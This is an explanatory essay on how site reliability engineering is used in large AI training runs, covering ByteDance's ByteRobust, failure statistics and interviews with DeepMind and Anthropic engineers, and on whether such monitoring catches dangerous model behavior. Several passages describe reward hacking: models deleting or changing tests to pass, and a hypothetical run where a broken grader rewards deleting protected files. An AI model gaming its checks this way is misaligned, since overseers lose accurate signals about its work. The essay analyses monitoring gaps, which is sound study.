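# Site Reliability Engineering in AI Training and Whether It Detects Dangerous Model Behavior

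## What site reliability engineering is and what a training run needs from it

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the discipline Google developed for keeping large computer services running. Software engineers set numerical reliability targets for a service, measure its performance against them, and write programs to automate repairs that operators used to do by hand. Laboratories that train large AI models now use the same methods, because a training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months and any one of them can fail. These methods work well for checking whether a run is making progress. It is less clear whether they can help engineers learn anything about the model it produces, including whether that model is dangerous.

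### Origins at Google

Ben Treynor Sloss joined Google in 2003 and took charge of a "Production Team" of seven engineers. He had worked only in software engineering until then, and he ran the team the way he would have wanted it run if he were a member. In Google's *Introduction*, he writes that site reliability engineering (SRE) is "what happens when you ask a software engineer to design an operations team". That text opens the standard book on the practice, *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), by Murphy, Beyer and colleagues. The publisher, O'Reilly, lists *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition*, by Beyer, Jones and colleagues (2026), for release in October 2026.

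Before SRE, companies usually divided the work between developers, who wrote the software, and system administrators, who ran it. This arrangement was easy to staff, but the administrators' team had to grow as traffic grew. The two groups' goals also conflicted, because developers wanted to release new features and administrators wanted nothing to break while they were on call. Google estimates that roughly 70% of outages come from changes to a live system, so the administrators' safest policy was to allow as few changes as possible.

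Neither side could quite say so openly. Instead, administrators added launch reviews, which might check for every problem that had ever caused an outage. Developers responded with fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" and "incremental updates", or split up the product so that fewer features needed review. Any gate that applies only to events with a certain name can be avoided by using a different name.

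Google staffed operations with people who could write software and would get bored doing things by hand. It capped operational work at 50% of their time so they could spend the rest automating it. Their duties cover availability, latency (how long a reply takes), performance, efficiency, change management, monitoring, emergency response and capacity planning. In Google's *The One With the Future of SRE and Matt Zelesko*, Zelesko, the company's head of SRE, describes the mission as enabling partner teams to move quickly while meeting reliability goals.

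### Indicators, objectives and the error budget

To end the quarrel over releases, Google needed both hiring and a rule that the two sides accepted before any particular dispute began. It based that rule on measurements.

A service level indicator (SLI) is a measured quantity, such as the share of requests that succeed. A service level objective (SLO) is the target for that quantity. Google's *Service Level Objectives* defines an SLO as an upper limit on the SLI or a range it must stay within. For example, an SLO could require average search latency to be less than 100 milliseconds. The error budget is the amount of failure the SLO allows in a given period. For availability, it is one minus the SLO.

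A service with an availability objective of 99.9% over 30 days may be down for 0.1% of that time. Thirty days contain 30 × 24 × 60 = 43,200 minutes, so the allowance is 43.2 minutes. Google's *Availability Table* lists the same figure for a month. At 99.99%, the allowance is 4.32 minutes.

Google prefers to count failed requests rather than downtime, since a service with machines all over the world is nearly always up somewhere. In an example from Google's *Embracing Risk*, a service must answer 99.999% of its queries in a quarter, so its error budget is 0.001% of them. An incident that causes 0.0002% of the quarter's queries to fail uses a fifth of that budget.

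An error budget constrains a team through a rule about what happens when the budget runs out. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out such a rule for a game service. If the service has overspent its budget in the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases, except security fixes and fixes for the highest-priority bugs, until the service meets its objective again. If the parties disagree about the calculation, the chief technology officer decides.

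Google rejects an error budget of zero for nearly everything, with pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as its exceptions, because users would gain almost nothing from it. Someone using a smartphone that works 99% of the time cannot tell a 99.99% reliable service from a 99.999% one, and each further improvement in reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the last. Google therefore treats unspent budget as a missed chance to release something.

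The budget also means that reliability engineers don't have to judge how risky a feature is. "SRE measures and enforces, but we do not assess or judge," Treynor Sloss tells an interviewer in Google's *In Conversation*. Developers know far more than his engineers about a feature's risks and how much it has been tested, so his engineers don't try to guess. As long as the indicator stays above the objective, developers may launch what they like. This reduces conflict between the two groups, but it also means that reliability engineers have no reason to step in when a harmful change doesn't affect the indicator.

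### The working practices

After an incident, engineers write a blameless postmortem, an account that looks for causes in systems and processes rather than for a person to punish. Google's *Postmortem Culture* traces the idea to healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can kill, and explains that people who fear punishment stop reporting problems. Teams typically write a postmortem after any data loss, downtime beyond a set threshold, or a monitoring failure that left someone to discover the problem manually. Treynor Sloss considers postmortems especially valuable when no automatic alert went off, because such incidents probably point to a gap in monitoring.

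Engineers must also be reachable at any hour, so they follow an on-call rotation, a schedule of who must answer automatic alerts. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of 5 minutes for services that users touch directly and 30 minutes for less urgent systems. Google's *On-Call* sets a target of at most two incidents per shift, so that engineers have time to follow up on each one. Software, rather than a person, interprets the measurements. It sends an alert if someone must act at once, opens a ticket if the matter can wait a few days, and logs everything else. Google expects nobody to read the logs unless something else prompts them to, so most of what a system records goes unread.

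A canary release applies a change to a small share of traffic first, while engineers watch for trouble. With an objective of 99.9%, a release that fails every request would use up the 30-day error budget in 43.2 minutes if it received all the traffic, but in 72 hours if it received 1%. If trouble appears, engineers perform a rollback, which returns the service to an earlier known state. They have to judge how large the canary should be and how long to wait, and waiting only helps with harm that shows up in the measurements before the wait ends.

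Automated recovery matters most where failures are frequent. Availability depends on how often a service breaks and how long each repair takes, and Treynor Sloss puts the fastest typical human response at two minutes. An objective of 99.9% availability allows 1.44 minutes of downtime a day, so a service that breaks completely once a day can meet it only if a machine does the repair. Google therefore builds layers of spare capacity that take over automatically, and the repair time for most failures is a matter of milliseconds.

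### What happens in a training run

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that a computer combines with input text to predict what comes next. Training means finding good values for these weights.

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model receives passages from an enormous collection of text and predicts each next word or fragment of a word. A program compares the predictions with the actual text and computes the error, called the loss. It then works out which small adjustment to each weight would reduce the loss and applies all the adjustments at once, which completes one step. A large run repeats this step many thousands of times, and engineers watch the loss fall.

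The resulting base model can continue almost any text but is not yet much use as an assistant. Developers then shape its behavior through post-training. They train it on example answers, and then usually by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be an ordinary program, such as one that runs tests on code the model has written, or another model. Its score is the reward signal. Training pushes the model toward whatever raises that score, whether or not that is what the developers intended.

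Both stages need many chips working in step. No single chip can hold a very large model, so engineers split the model across a group of chips, and each chip waits for results from others in its group. Many such groups work in parallel on different parts of the data. Usually, the groups combine their proposed adjustments to the weights at the end of each step, and every group applies the same combined adjustment. If one group went ahead alone, its copy of the weights would drift away from the others, and there would no longer be a single model to train. The slowest chip therefore limits the speed of the whole run, and one failed chip can stop thousands of working ones. In a search engine, by contrast, when one server fails, another can answer the next query.

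Suppose a chip fails on average once in five years, or 43,800 hours. Among 10,000 such chips, one would fail about every 4.4 hours, interrupting a 90-day run nearly 500 times. Real failure rates differ, and networks, storage and software also fail, but the same calculation applies.

A run can resume after a failure from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights and training state. If the run in this example saves one every hour, each failure loses half an hour of work on average. If engineers then need an hour to find the broken machine and restart, only about 72% of the elapsed time produces lasting progress. Engineers call this share goodput or the effective training time ratio. Saving checkpoints every ten minutes and restarting automatically in ten minutes would raise it to roughly 94%, ignoring the time it takes to write the checkpoints. On a cluster that is very expensive to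 build and power, that difference justifies a sizable reliability team.

So a training run mostly needs the last of Google's SRE practices, automated recovery. Software has to detect a failure, find the faulty machine, swap in a spare, load the latest checkpoint and resume training. Reinforcement learning adds more components that can fail, because the run also has to generate the model's attempts, provide somewhere for them to execute code, and keep the graders available.

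### Three kinds of failure

All of this deals with a run that stops. This kind of failure is the easiest to recognize, because progress ceases or an error message appears, and everyone involved agrees that it is bad. A run that slows down also belongs in this category.

A run can also finish on schedule but produce a model that does its task poorly, which is a problem of model quality. The training data may have contained many duplicates, or the adjustments at each step may have been too large. Hardware can also be the cause. In silent data corruption, a fault produces wrong numbers without raising an error, and the run continues with them. Researchers check for poor quality using the loss and scores on standard tests, and rolling back to an earlier checkpoint often helps.

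The remaining possibility is a behavior hazard, a tendency or capability of the trained model that could cause harm even when every machine works as intended. For example, a model in reinforcement learning might be given programs with bugs and rewarded by a grader when a program passes its tests. Some attempts fix the bug, but others pass by deleting the failing test. If deletion is easier, training will make it more common. Meanwhile the chips are healthy, the checkpoints save on time and the reward climbs, perhaps faster than it would if the model were learning to fix bugs. Someone watching only the graphs would think the run was succeeding, but reading a few of the attempts would reveal the deleted tests.

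A model may also be hazardous because it is competent. For example, a high score on a test of finding security flaws is a reason for concern because it indicates that the model has become very good at finding them.

Poor quality and behavior hazards overlap. An assistant that recommends wrong doses of a medicine is both bad at its task and dangerous. For reliability engineering, the useful distinction is whether the ordinary measures get worse. That assistant should score lower on a medical test, so someone who has never thought about dangerous behavior may still catch the problem. The model that deletes tests is harder to catch this way because its own grader gives it a higher score.

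### Two forms of the question

The question of whether SRE detects dangerous model behavior can mean two things. The narrower question is whether the measures reliability engineers use leave out model behavior.

None of the eight duties Google lists for SRE concerns the content of what a service produces. Google says that correctness matters for all systems and is worth tracking, but that it is often a property of the data more than the infrastructure and is "usually not an SRE responsibility to meet". For a batch job, which processes records with no user waiting, Google measures availability by the share of records processed successfully. The natural equivalent in a training run is the share of steps that succeed. A step succeeds if every chip finishes and the weights update, even if the update makes the model slightly more likely to delete tests.

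The definitions don't require this, however. An indicator can be any carefully defined quantitative measure of some aspect of the service, and Google advises teams to start from what users care about, even if it is hard to measure. A laboratory could define an indicator as the share of sampled attempts in which the model tampers with its tests, set an objective for it, and page an engineer when that share rises. The definitions alone therefore cannot settle the narrow question, which depends on what laboratories have chosen to measure and whom they alert when the measurement changes.

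The wider question is whether anyone else in the laboratory monitors the model's behavior and has as much authority to stop work as the reliability engineers do. If someone does, it hardly matters that reliability engineers monitor other things.

Equal authority is a demanding standard, because SRE's authority at Google depends on several things. SREs and developers agree on the objective in advance, a monitoring system that belongs to neither measures performance against it, and a rule freezes releases when the objective is missed. Management also backs the freeze. Treynor Sloss recalls that a few disputes went to a vice president and eventually to the chief executive, who always sided with the SRE team, until people stopped trying. He admits that other companies may not offer such support. The rule also works only as long as the people in charge leave the objective unchanged. Treynor Sloss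 tells developers that they cannot change their minds once they have missed it, but Google also notes that a team that has trouble launching features may choose to loosen its objective and so increase its error budget.

Finance has an arrangement closer to what detecting dangerous model behavior would require. John Li, a Google reliability engineer who used to work at a proprietary trading company, describes it in Google's *Lessons Learned from Other Industries*. An enforcement team separate from the traders watches the trading floor, and its first response to an abnormality is to shut the system down. Only that team can restart it, even when the delay makes traders miss a profitable opportunity.

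An AI laboratory may well have people who study how its models behave and write careful reports. They have comparable power only if their findings are launch-blocking, meaning a bad result stops a release by rule, or if they can halt a training run while the chips are healthy and the reward is still rising.

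## ByteDance's automated recovery system and what it monitors

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, trains its language models on a system called ByteRobust, which can stop a run without waiting for an engineer to decide. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) describes how the system finds faulty machines, replaces them and resumes training. ByteRobust is designed to maximize effective training time.

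### Why a large run needs automatic recovery

If any one machine can stop a job, adding machines shortens the time between stops. Suppose each machine fails independently at an average rate r. Then N machines fail at a combined rate of N × r, and the job's mean time to failure is 1/(N × r), so doubling the number of machines halves that time.

Large training clusters fail often even when their parts are reliable. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that training chips use to communicate, cites an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the graphics processors on which most laboratories train. Even if each network link lasted five years on average, the first link failure would probably come within half an hour. *FFTrainer* (2025) puts the mean time between failures of most commodity GPUs at 80,000 to 100,000 hours, or roughly 9 to 11 years, so 16,384 of them would produce a failure every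 five or six hours. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on that many GPUs and had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, according to *MoFa* (2025). That is about one every three hours, a higher rate because networks, storage and software fail too.

Meta has also checked the 1/N rule against its own records. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 months of jobs on two research clusters. It reports a mean time to failure of 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 GPUs and 1.8 hours for jobs on 16,384. Those figures don't fit the rule, since sixteen times as many GPUs should have cut 7.9 hours to about half an hour.

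The main reason is that Meta observed the 7.9 hours but calculated the 1.8. To calculate it, Meta pooled all jobs on more than 128 GPUs in the larger cluster and found 6.5 failures per 1,000 node-days, where a node is a server with eight GPUs. A job on 16,384 GPUs uses 2,048 nodes, so it should fail 2,048 × 0.0065 = 13.3 times a day, or once every 1.8 hours. Applying the same rate to other job sizes shows where the predictions differ from the observations.

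| GPUs in the job | Mean time to failure at the pooled rate | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 154 days | 47.7 days |
| 1,024 | 29 hours | 7.9 hours |
| About 4,000 | About 7 hours | About 10 hours |
| 16,384 | 1.8 hours | No observation |

Between 8 and 1,024 GPUs, the observed times to failure fall roughly as 1/N. Dividing 47.7 days by 128 gives 8.9 hours. But jobs of both sizes failed more than three times as often as the pooled rate predicts. Kokolis and colleagues attribute the irregularity of smaller jobs mostly to experimental use, which made nodes fail in related groups. One 1,024-GPU job failed and restarted 35 times, which probably lowered the average time for jobs of that size. The failure rate on Meta's clusters also changed over the year, from about 2.5 to 17.5 per 1,000 node-days. These patterns violate the 1/N rule's assumption that failures are independent and occur at a constant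 rate.

Failure rates don't carry over well between clusters either. *Leto* (2026) cites a production study in which Nvidia's H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as the older A100s. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta, 2026) gives a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, almost exactly what the 2024 rate predicts. But the team's own job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs per server, that rate would mean a failure every 50 minutes on 100,000 GPUs.

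On either figure, a slow restart wastes much of the training time. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting all 100,000 GPUs took up to ten minutes, which would leave eight productive minutes out of every 18, or 44%. They raised the productive share to 80% by dividing the machines into large groups and restarting only the group with the failure while the others kept training.

A 90-day run loses 2.7 days at 97% effective training time, 9 days at 90%, and about 50 days at 44%.

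### The faults ByteRobust handles

ByteDance's earlier system, MegaScale, had already automated much of the repair work. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin et al., 2024) reports a run on more than 10,000 GPUs that lasted several weeks, restarted over 100 times and kept its effective training time above 90%. Each machine sent regular status messages, and the system began a recovery when a message was missing or showed an error. But if network traffic dropped sharply without stopping, MegaScale could only alert a person to investigate. ByteRobust automates more of that investigation.

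Over three months, ByteDance recorded about 55,000 incidents across 778,135 training jobs. About 72% were what Wan and colleagues call explicit failures, such as a GPU program crash or a full disk, which leave an error message or an exit code. Another 11% were implicit failures, in which a job hangs, slows down or produces invalid numbers with no indication of the cause.

The other 17% were deliberate stops to change the job's code or data. Over a run of several months, engineers keep making the code faster and adjusting the training data, and some of these changes introduce bugs. ByteRobust therefore treats human error as an ordinary cause of failure, alongside broken hardware.

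### Finding and removing a faulty machine

During training, ByteRobust runs light checks on every machine, covering the operating system every 2 seconds, the GPUs every 10 and the network every 30. Without these checks, a problem would typically go unnoticed for about ten minutes, until communication timed out. If a check points clearly to one machine, such as one whose GPU has disappeared, the system stops the job and evicts that machine at once. Network faults often clear up by themselves, so the system usually waits for a second alert within five minutes before acting.

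When a crash has no obvious cause, ByteRobust runs Nvidia's diagnostic program and tests the connections, first inside each machine and then between neighboring machines. It removes any machine that fails. If they all pass, it restarts the job on the assumption that the fault was temporary. If the job crashes again, it rolls back the engineers' latest code changes, which may have caused the crash.

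When even that fails, ByteRobust replays a reduced version of the job on small groups of machines. In an example from Wan and colleagues, the system first sorts 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, into six groups of four consecutive numbers, and the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. It then regroups them by the remainder when their number is divided by six, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both failing groups. Some faults appear only when machines communicate with each other, so testing them in groups can reveal faults that testing them individually would miss.

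A job that hangs requires another method because it writes nothing to the logs. ByteRobust collects a stack trace from every training process, which lists the functions the process is currently executing. Healthy machines should mostly be at the same point, so the system compares the traces and flags the machines that differ. It then evicts the whole group of machines that the flagged ones belong to. On a 9,600-GPU job, this can mean removing eight machines when only one or two are bad. ByteDance accepts this because thousands of GPUs would sit idle during an exact diagnosis.

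Simple measures resolve most of the failures these methods handle. Across 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs each, immediate eviction after a live check resolved 32.5% of failures, a plain restart 22.7%, and a code rollback 9.2%, while only 1.2% needed the replay.

### Restoring the run

ByteRobust keeps spare machines ready, with their software installed and their hardware checked. It uses past failures to estimate how many machines are likely to break at once and keeps enough spares to cover 99% of cases, which is four spares for a job on 1,024 machines.

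ByteRobust also saves a checkpoint after every training step, which reduces training speed by less than 0.9%. Each machine stores its part of the checkpoint in ordinary memory and sends a second copy to a machine outside the groups that ByteRobust might evict along with it. A restart therefore loses very little work. Engineers who keep checkpoints on remote storage typically save only about every 30 minutes.

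The system applies code changes through the same procedure. It stops the run immediately for urgent fixes but holds other changes until the next failure, when the run has to restart anyway. If no failure occurs within a set period, such as 24 hours, the system applies them then.

In the longest job that Wan and colleagues report, ByteDance pretrained a model with over 70 billion weights on 9,600 GPUs for three months. The running average of effective training time peaked at 97%, then fell somewhat after engineers introduced training on longer texts and the new code failed several times. ByteRobust resolved 175 incidents in this job, 128 of them by evicting a machine and restarting automatically. If the job lost 3% of its time, or 2.7 days, that averages about 22 minutes per incident.

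### What the system reads about the model

Nearly everything in this process concerns machines, networks and code. ByteRobust reads three measurements of the model being trained.

ByteDance's system monitors the loss, the error in the model's predictions, and treats a fivefold rise as a sign of a fault. Such a jump can result from bad data, unstable training or a chip that is calculating wrongly. The loss falls as the model gets better at predicting its training text, including any instructions for making a nerve agent that the text contains.

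ByteRobust also monitors the gradient norm. The gradient shows how the loss would change with each weight, and training uses it to adjust the weights. Its norm is a single number for its overall size. ByteRobust again treats a fivefold jump as a warning, since one bad update can undo a lot of learning. But the norm doesn't show which behavior an update makes more likely.

The third signal is NaN, short for "not a number", which a computer produces when a calculation has no valid result, such as zero divided by zero. One NaN can spread through all later calculations and make the model useless. It may come from a bug, bad data or faulty hardware.

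Some of ByteRobust's other tests run a model without examining the one in training. After a NaN, for example, each machine can test its arithmetic by loading a small reference model with fixed weights, running one step on a fixed input and comparing the result bit by bit with the correct one. Engineers who restart a run with new code sometimes test the code by going back a few steps and checking that the loss comes out exactly the same.

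ByteDance evaluates its models during training. In one incident, a job hung during an evaluation of the model's general abilities, and ByteRobust traced the problem to six machines and replaced them. Several days of testing then showed that two of the six had defective GPU cores. ByteRobust reacted because the evaluation had stopped. Evaluation scores are not among the signals that trigger it, so a disturbing result would not have led it to stop the run. ByteDance may have staff who study such results.

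### Silent data corruption

These signals work best on faults with obvious effects, which silent data corruption often lacks. The groups of machines combine their adjustments at each step, so one wrong number can affect every copy of the model.

Silent corruption is no longer rare. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Meta's report of six interruptions from silent corruption during 54 days of Llama 3 training, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. At ByteDance, Nvidia's diagnostic program catches only about 70% of such faults. Incidents with NaN values, which silent corruption sometimes causes, took ByteRobust an average of 71 minutes to resolve, compared with about a minute and a half for ordinary GPU errors.

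*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on faulty servers, which a cloud provider had withdrawn from use, with the same models trained on healthy servers. The study controlled the software so that any difference had to come from the hardware. Most errors were small, but some models still ended up with different weights, and in some cases the loss spiked. *TrainSDC* (2026), which examines deliberately introduced faults, adds that the size of the first disturbance does not reliably predict the harm. Some large errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and do lasting damage. A threshold at five times the normal value may therefore catch an error that would have faded and miss one that lasts.

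If the software detects a suspicious update quickly, the repair can take little extra computation. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) recomputed the latest training step whenever an update looked harmful. This worked on models with up to 1.3 billion weights, which are tiny compared with production models.

Sometimes engineers find a broken machine by testing the model. In Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues count 37 interruptions from invalid numbers or silent corruption. Engineers found some of these through model evaluations, and traced all 37 to seven servers after investigations that took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring weights out of two trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Kokolis and colleagues report that silent corruption rarely led to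 complaints from users of Meta's research clusters. This is weak evidence that the corruption was harmless, since a researcher is unlikely to notice that a model is slightly worse than it should have been.

Reliability work at Meta already includes examining the model. Those evaluations helped because the damage showed up in the results, but a training run that rewards the wrong behavior may not change the results of ordinary tests.

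### Two runs with the same alerts

Suppose a laboratory starts two post-training runs, each on 1,024 GPUs for 30 days with 97% effective training time. Both are meant to teach a model to free up disk space on a server without deleting any files the user wants to keep. In run A, the grader checks how much space the model freed and whether the protected files are still there. In run B, someone entered the wrong folder name, so the grader looks for those files in a backup copy and always finds them. Deleting everything therefore earns full marks in run B, and is also the easiest way to free up space.

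The table shows what ByteRobust's alerts would do, with invented figures for the models' behavior.

| Measurement | Run A | Run B | ByteRobust's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine and network checks | Normal | Normal | No alert |
| Training speed | Steady | Steady | No alert |
| Loss and gradient norm | No fivefold jump | No fivefold jump | No alert |
| NaN values | None | None | No alert |
| Reward | Rises | Rises a little faster | Not a listed signal |
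| Attempts that delete a protected file | Fall to 1% | Rise to 70% | Not a listed signal |

If a GPU broke in either run, the same alert would fire, and ByteRobust would replace the machine and resume training, even in run B, which teaches the model to delete files.

Wan and colleagues report production results only for pretraining, but *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) compares ByteRobust with a recovery system for reinforcement learning. The paper counts the time spent generating attempts and updating the weights as effective training time. By this measure, run B has 29.1 productive days, the same as run A.

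Monitoring more signals would improve the odds of catching the mistake. In *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced 16 types of fault into small post-training runs that used eight GPUs and an arithmetic task. In one, the model exploits a flaw in the grader, and in another, the weights almost stop changing although the run appears to continue. Their software monitored the reward, the length and variety of the model's responses, and how far its behavior had drifted from the starting point.

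The software scored 88% on obvious faults and 74% on subtle ones, on a measure that penalizes both missed faults and false alarms. Its score for identifying the type of fault fell further, from 86% to 42%. Run B might well be a subtle case. Its model would probably give shorter responses, since deleting everything takes few commands, but so would a model that had become more efficient. The laboratory would also normally have only one of the two runs, and without run A for comparison, run B's slightly steeper reward curve would look like a good sign.

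Counting the protected files that disappear in a sample of attempts would expose the problem quickly, but someone has to think of counting them.

### What a checkpoint repairs and what it preserves

A checkpoint contains the model's weights and a running record of recent adjustments, which the training program uses to calculate the next ones. Loading a checkpoint undoes any changes to the model since it was saved. This is enough to recover from a crash. After a spike in the loss, engineers can return to an earlier checkpoint and skip the data that caused the spike. They can also repair silent corruption if they have a checkpoint from before it began. The latest one may already contain the corruption, especially when the system saves a checkpoint after every step.

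A checkpoint preserves whatever the model had learned when it was saved. Suppose run B's grader worked correctly until someone changed the folder name on day 12, and an engineer noticed the deletions on day 20. Restarting from the latest checkpoint would restore a model that had been rewarded for deleting files for eight days. Restarting from a day 12 checkpoint, if someone had kept one, would remove that training but also discard eight days of work, about three times what a 90-day run at 97% loses to all its failures.

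Even then, the mistake would still be in the grader, which is a separate program that the checkpoint doesn't contain. Unless someone corrected the folder name, the model would start learning to delete files again. ByteRobust can roll back recent code changes, which would undo the edit from day 12 if the grader's code were among them. But it does this only after code errors or crashes that a restart doesn't fix, and run B has neither.

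## What reliability engineers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic say their job covers

ByteRobust reacts only to the signals its designers gave it, but a reliability engineer can look into anything that seems odd, so it matters what these engineers think their job is. Two have described it at length. Damion Yates set up the reliability engineering team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and still works there. Todd Underwood founded Google's SRE group for machine learning, moved to OpenAI, and then became head of reliability at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Yates talks about keeping chips and researchers busy. Underwood thinks that engineers who ignore a model's quality are measuring the wrong thing.

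### Keeping Gemini's training running

Yates gave his account in a 2026 episode of Google's podcast for reliability engineers. He had moved to DeepMind from another part of Google about ten years earlier. The laboratory then had 100 to 200 people and no public service to keep running, so outages didn't seem critical. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had told staff that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental tasks, was ten years away. Yates jokes that an hour's outage would have delayed it by only an hour.

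DeepMind wanted someone who knew how to raise a quota, the amount of Google's computing power that a group may use. It hadn't asked for a reliability team. When a data center had no free chips, researchers would tell each other to switch to another. Yates spent about his first six months helping people who were stuck, but he also wrote software to measure how many chips were in use and send a warning before they ran out. Google's dashboards already showed each job's memory and CPU use, but they had no data on GPUs.

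He also taught researchers how large shared systems fail. Some of their programs crashed if a single request to another service went unanswered, and he had to point out that a program can retry the request. In his course, he told people to expect failures and save checkpoints, though some researchers admitted that they would rather hope for the best and rerun the experiment if it died. Yates calls luck an enemy because a team whose system happens to stay up sees no reason to monitor it.

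DeepMind now has about 6,000 people, and Yates puts his own team at about five, so it has to choose whom to help. He goes mainly by what leadership tells him is important. That includes Gemini, Google's main family of models, whose training his team supports. He also considers the size of the job, and he favors teams that have already tried to make their own systems reliable over those that built only features and want someone else to add the monitoring.

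The chips training a large model work in lockstep, so one failure idles all of them. Restarting the run is usually quicker than moving smaller experiments onto the idle chips, so DeepMind tends to keep them reserved and unused for an hour while engineers make the repair. Yates compares this loss to an outage in one of Google's public services.

Researchers' time is also scarce. A few years ago, Yates heard that research scientists were DeepMind's most expensive resource, so his team shared responsibility for problems that kept them from building and testing their code.

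Yates doesn't mention model behavior, evaluations of Gemini, its reward signals, or anyone who could ask his team to stop a run because of what the model was learning. His criteria wouldn't give a project extra attention because its model might be dangerous, unless leadership called it important for that reason.

This is weak evidence about DeepMind as a whole. The hosts never asked about the model's behavior, and much of the conversation is about the team's history. Other groups also share the work, including a Gemini infrastructure team that built the lockstep training system and Google's own SREs, who look after the underlying machines. Yates's team has no part in serving Gemini to the public. Someone else at DeepMind could be studying the model closely, and Yates might have had no reason to mention it.

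Yates's team has also taken on work that has little to do with uptime, apparently because nobody else was doing it. The team helped with security incidents, sometimes at night, and managed who belonged to which access group. DeepMind now has a security team of at least 50 people, but Yates's engineers still receive some requests that should go to that team.

### Quality as the only objective

Underwood has argued since at least 2022 that reliability engineers can't leave the model out of their job. In *SRE and ML*, slides for a talk he gave while still at Google, he calls quality "the only true end-to-end ML SLI" (machine learning service level indicator), meaning that it covers everything from the training data to the answer a user receives. A drop in quality means something is wrong, whether a changed model, broken data or a change in the world since training. If quality is good by the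 measures a company cares about, everything else must be working well enough.

He gives an example in Google's *The One With AI and Todd Underwood*, an interview from his time at Anthropic. A company uses a model to check payments for fraud. The servers are running, the model is up to date, and every request gets an answer, but the model labels every payment fraudulent, so the company can't accept any money. An indicator that counts answered requests would read 100%, but Underwood considers the system down. He would say the same if Amazon's recommendation system started offering every customer a robot that cleans cat litter.

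SREs who work on such systems tend to think "model quality, not my problem", he tells the hosts. He replies that a company runs the system only because the model does something useful, and once the model stops doing that, there is no service left to keep reliable. In his 2022 slides, he explains that SREs are reluctant because they don't like being responsible for metrics they can't control, and they neither design nor train the models. Quality is also poorly defined in many companies, which leave it to specialists and don't monitor it continuously.

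Underwood accepts that a reliability engineer can't fix every bad model. If a brand-new model is terrible, he thinks the person who launched it should take it back. But if a model has worked for two to four weeks, nobody has touched it, and it suddenly produces garbage along with five other models, the fault is probably in the systems they share, so it's his problem. Claude had faults of this kind in August and early September 2025, when three infrastructure bugs made its answers worse, according to the company's account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) in *Anthropic*.

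The rule would assign most behavior hazards to the model's developers, since a habit learned in training is present from the model's first day in use. The clues can also conflict. If a company trained six models with the same faulty grader, all six might misbehave, which points to a shared system, but each would have done so since its launch, which points to its developers. The rule is also useful only after someone has noticed that something is wrong with a model.

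Whether a quality objective catches dangerous behavior depends largely on what the company counts as quality. The fraud model fails at its own task, but a chatbot that competently helps someone plan an attack would score well on helpfulness. Underwood doesn't say that his objective should cover that kind of behavior.

He does describe one overlap between safety and reliability. Anthropic runs live checks on conversations to stop people from obtaining harmful content, such as help with biological weapons. A fault in those checks can block every session, which effectively takes the service down. The opposite fault, letting everything through, would leave availability at 100% and give users no reason to complain.

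Underwood also says that an AI system asked to make code pass a test will often change the test. He finds this very human and says plenty of software engineers do the same. He was discussing coding tools and doesn't connect this behavior to his argument about quality, but a laboratory that made model quality its objective would presumably want to know how often its model did this.

### Quality comes too late to steer a run

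While at OpenAI, Underwood (2024) applied the same argument to training in *Do Re MI for Training Metrics*. He points out that a training system can read its data, update the weights and stay up for months, and still achieve nothing if the model is no good. If a system crashed constantly and somehow produced an excellent model, he would call that a mystery but not a failure.

Underwood's definition of uptime resembles goodput, but he counts time as progress only if the model becomes able to do something new or gets better at something it could already do. If a later test shows that a model got worse over two days, he doesn't count those days as uptime, even if every chip was working. ByteDance's effective training time has no such correction. But even under Underwood's definition, the run in which a model learns to delete files might count as uptime, because the model gets better at freeing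 disk space.

Engineers can't wait for quality results before deciding whether to intervene. Evaluations take minutes or hours, people disagree about what to measure, and the results are imprecise. An engineer can find the machine that is slow or corrupting data, but a poor evaluation result at the end of the day shows only that something went wrong.

Underwood therefore recommends proxies, quick measurements that stand in for the slow one. Two are uptime and throughput, which compares the text a system processes per second with the theoretical maximum for its chips. He warns that nobody reaches even 70% of that maximum. He also tracks machine health, which is the number of machines that work and can be trusted not to corrupt data, divided by the number the company is paying for.

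These proxies make sense because systems faults spoil models very often, in his experience almost more often than bad designs or bad data. But the proxies would miss some of his own examples. He describes wasting eight hours training on files from the wrong directory, which looked enough like the right ones that the model processed them anyway. The machines would have been healthy and the throughput normal. Someone can also run yesterday's configuration with today's model. The wrong folder name that trained a model to delete protected files is the same kind of mistake, and it would leave all the fast measurements unchanged.

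### Why SRE's usual methods work poorly on models

*Unsolved Problems in MLOps* (2025), by Underwood and Niall Murphy, who co-wrote Google's SRE book, examines how engineers run models that are already in use. MLOps is the work of building, deploying, monitoring and retiring machine-learning models. The paper leaves aside AGI and the effects of AI on society, and covers only how to make reasonable uses of machine learning reliable. Even within that scope, it concludes that engineers can't easily reuse the classical methods. A model may give different answers to the same request, which an ordinary program should not do. Its behavior also depends on its training data as much as on any code.

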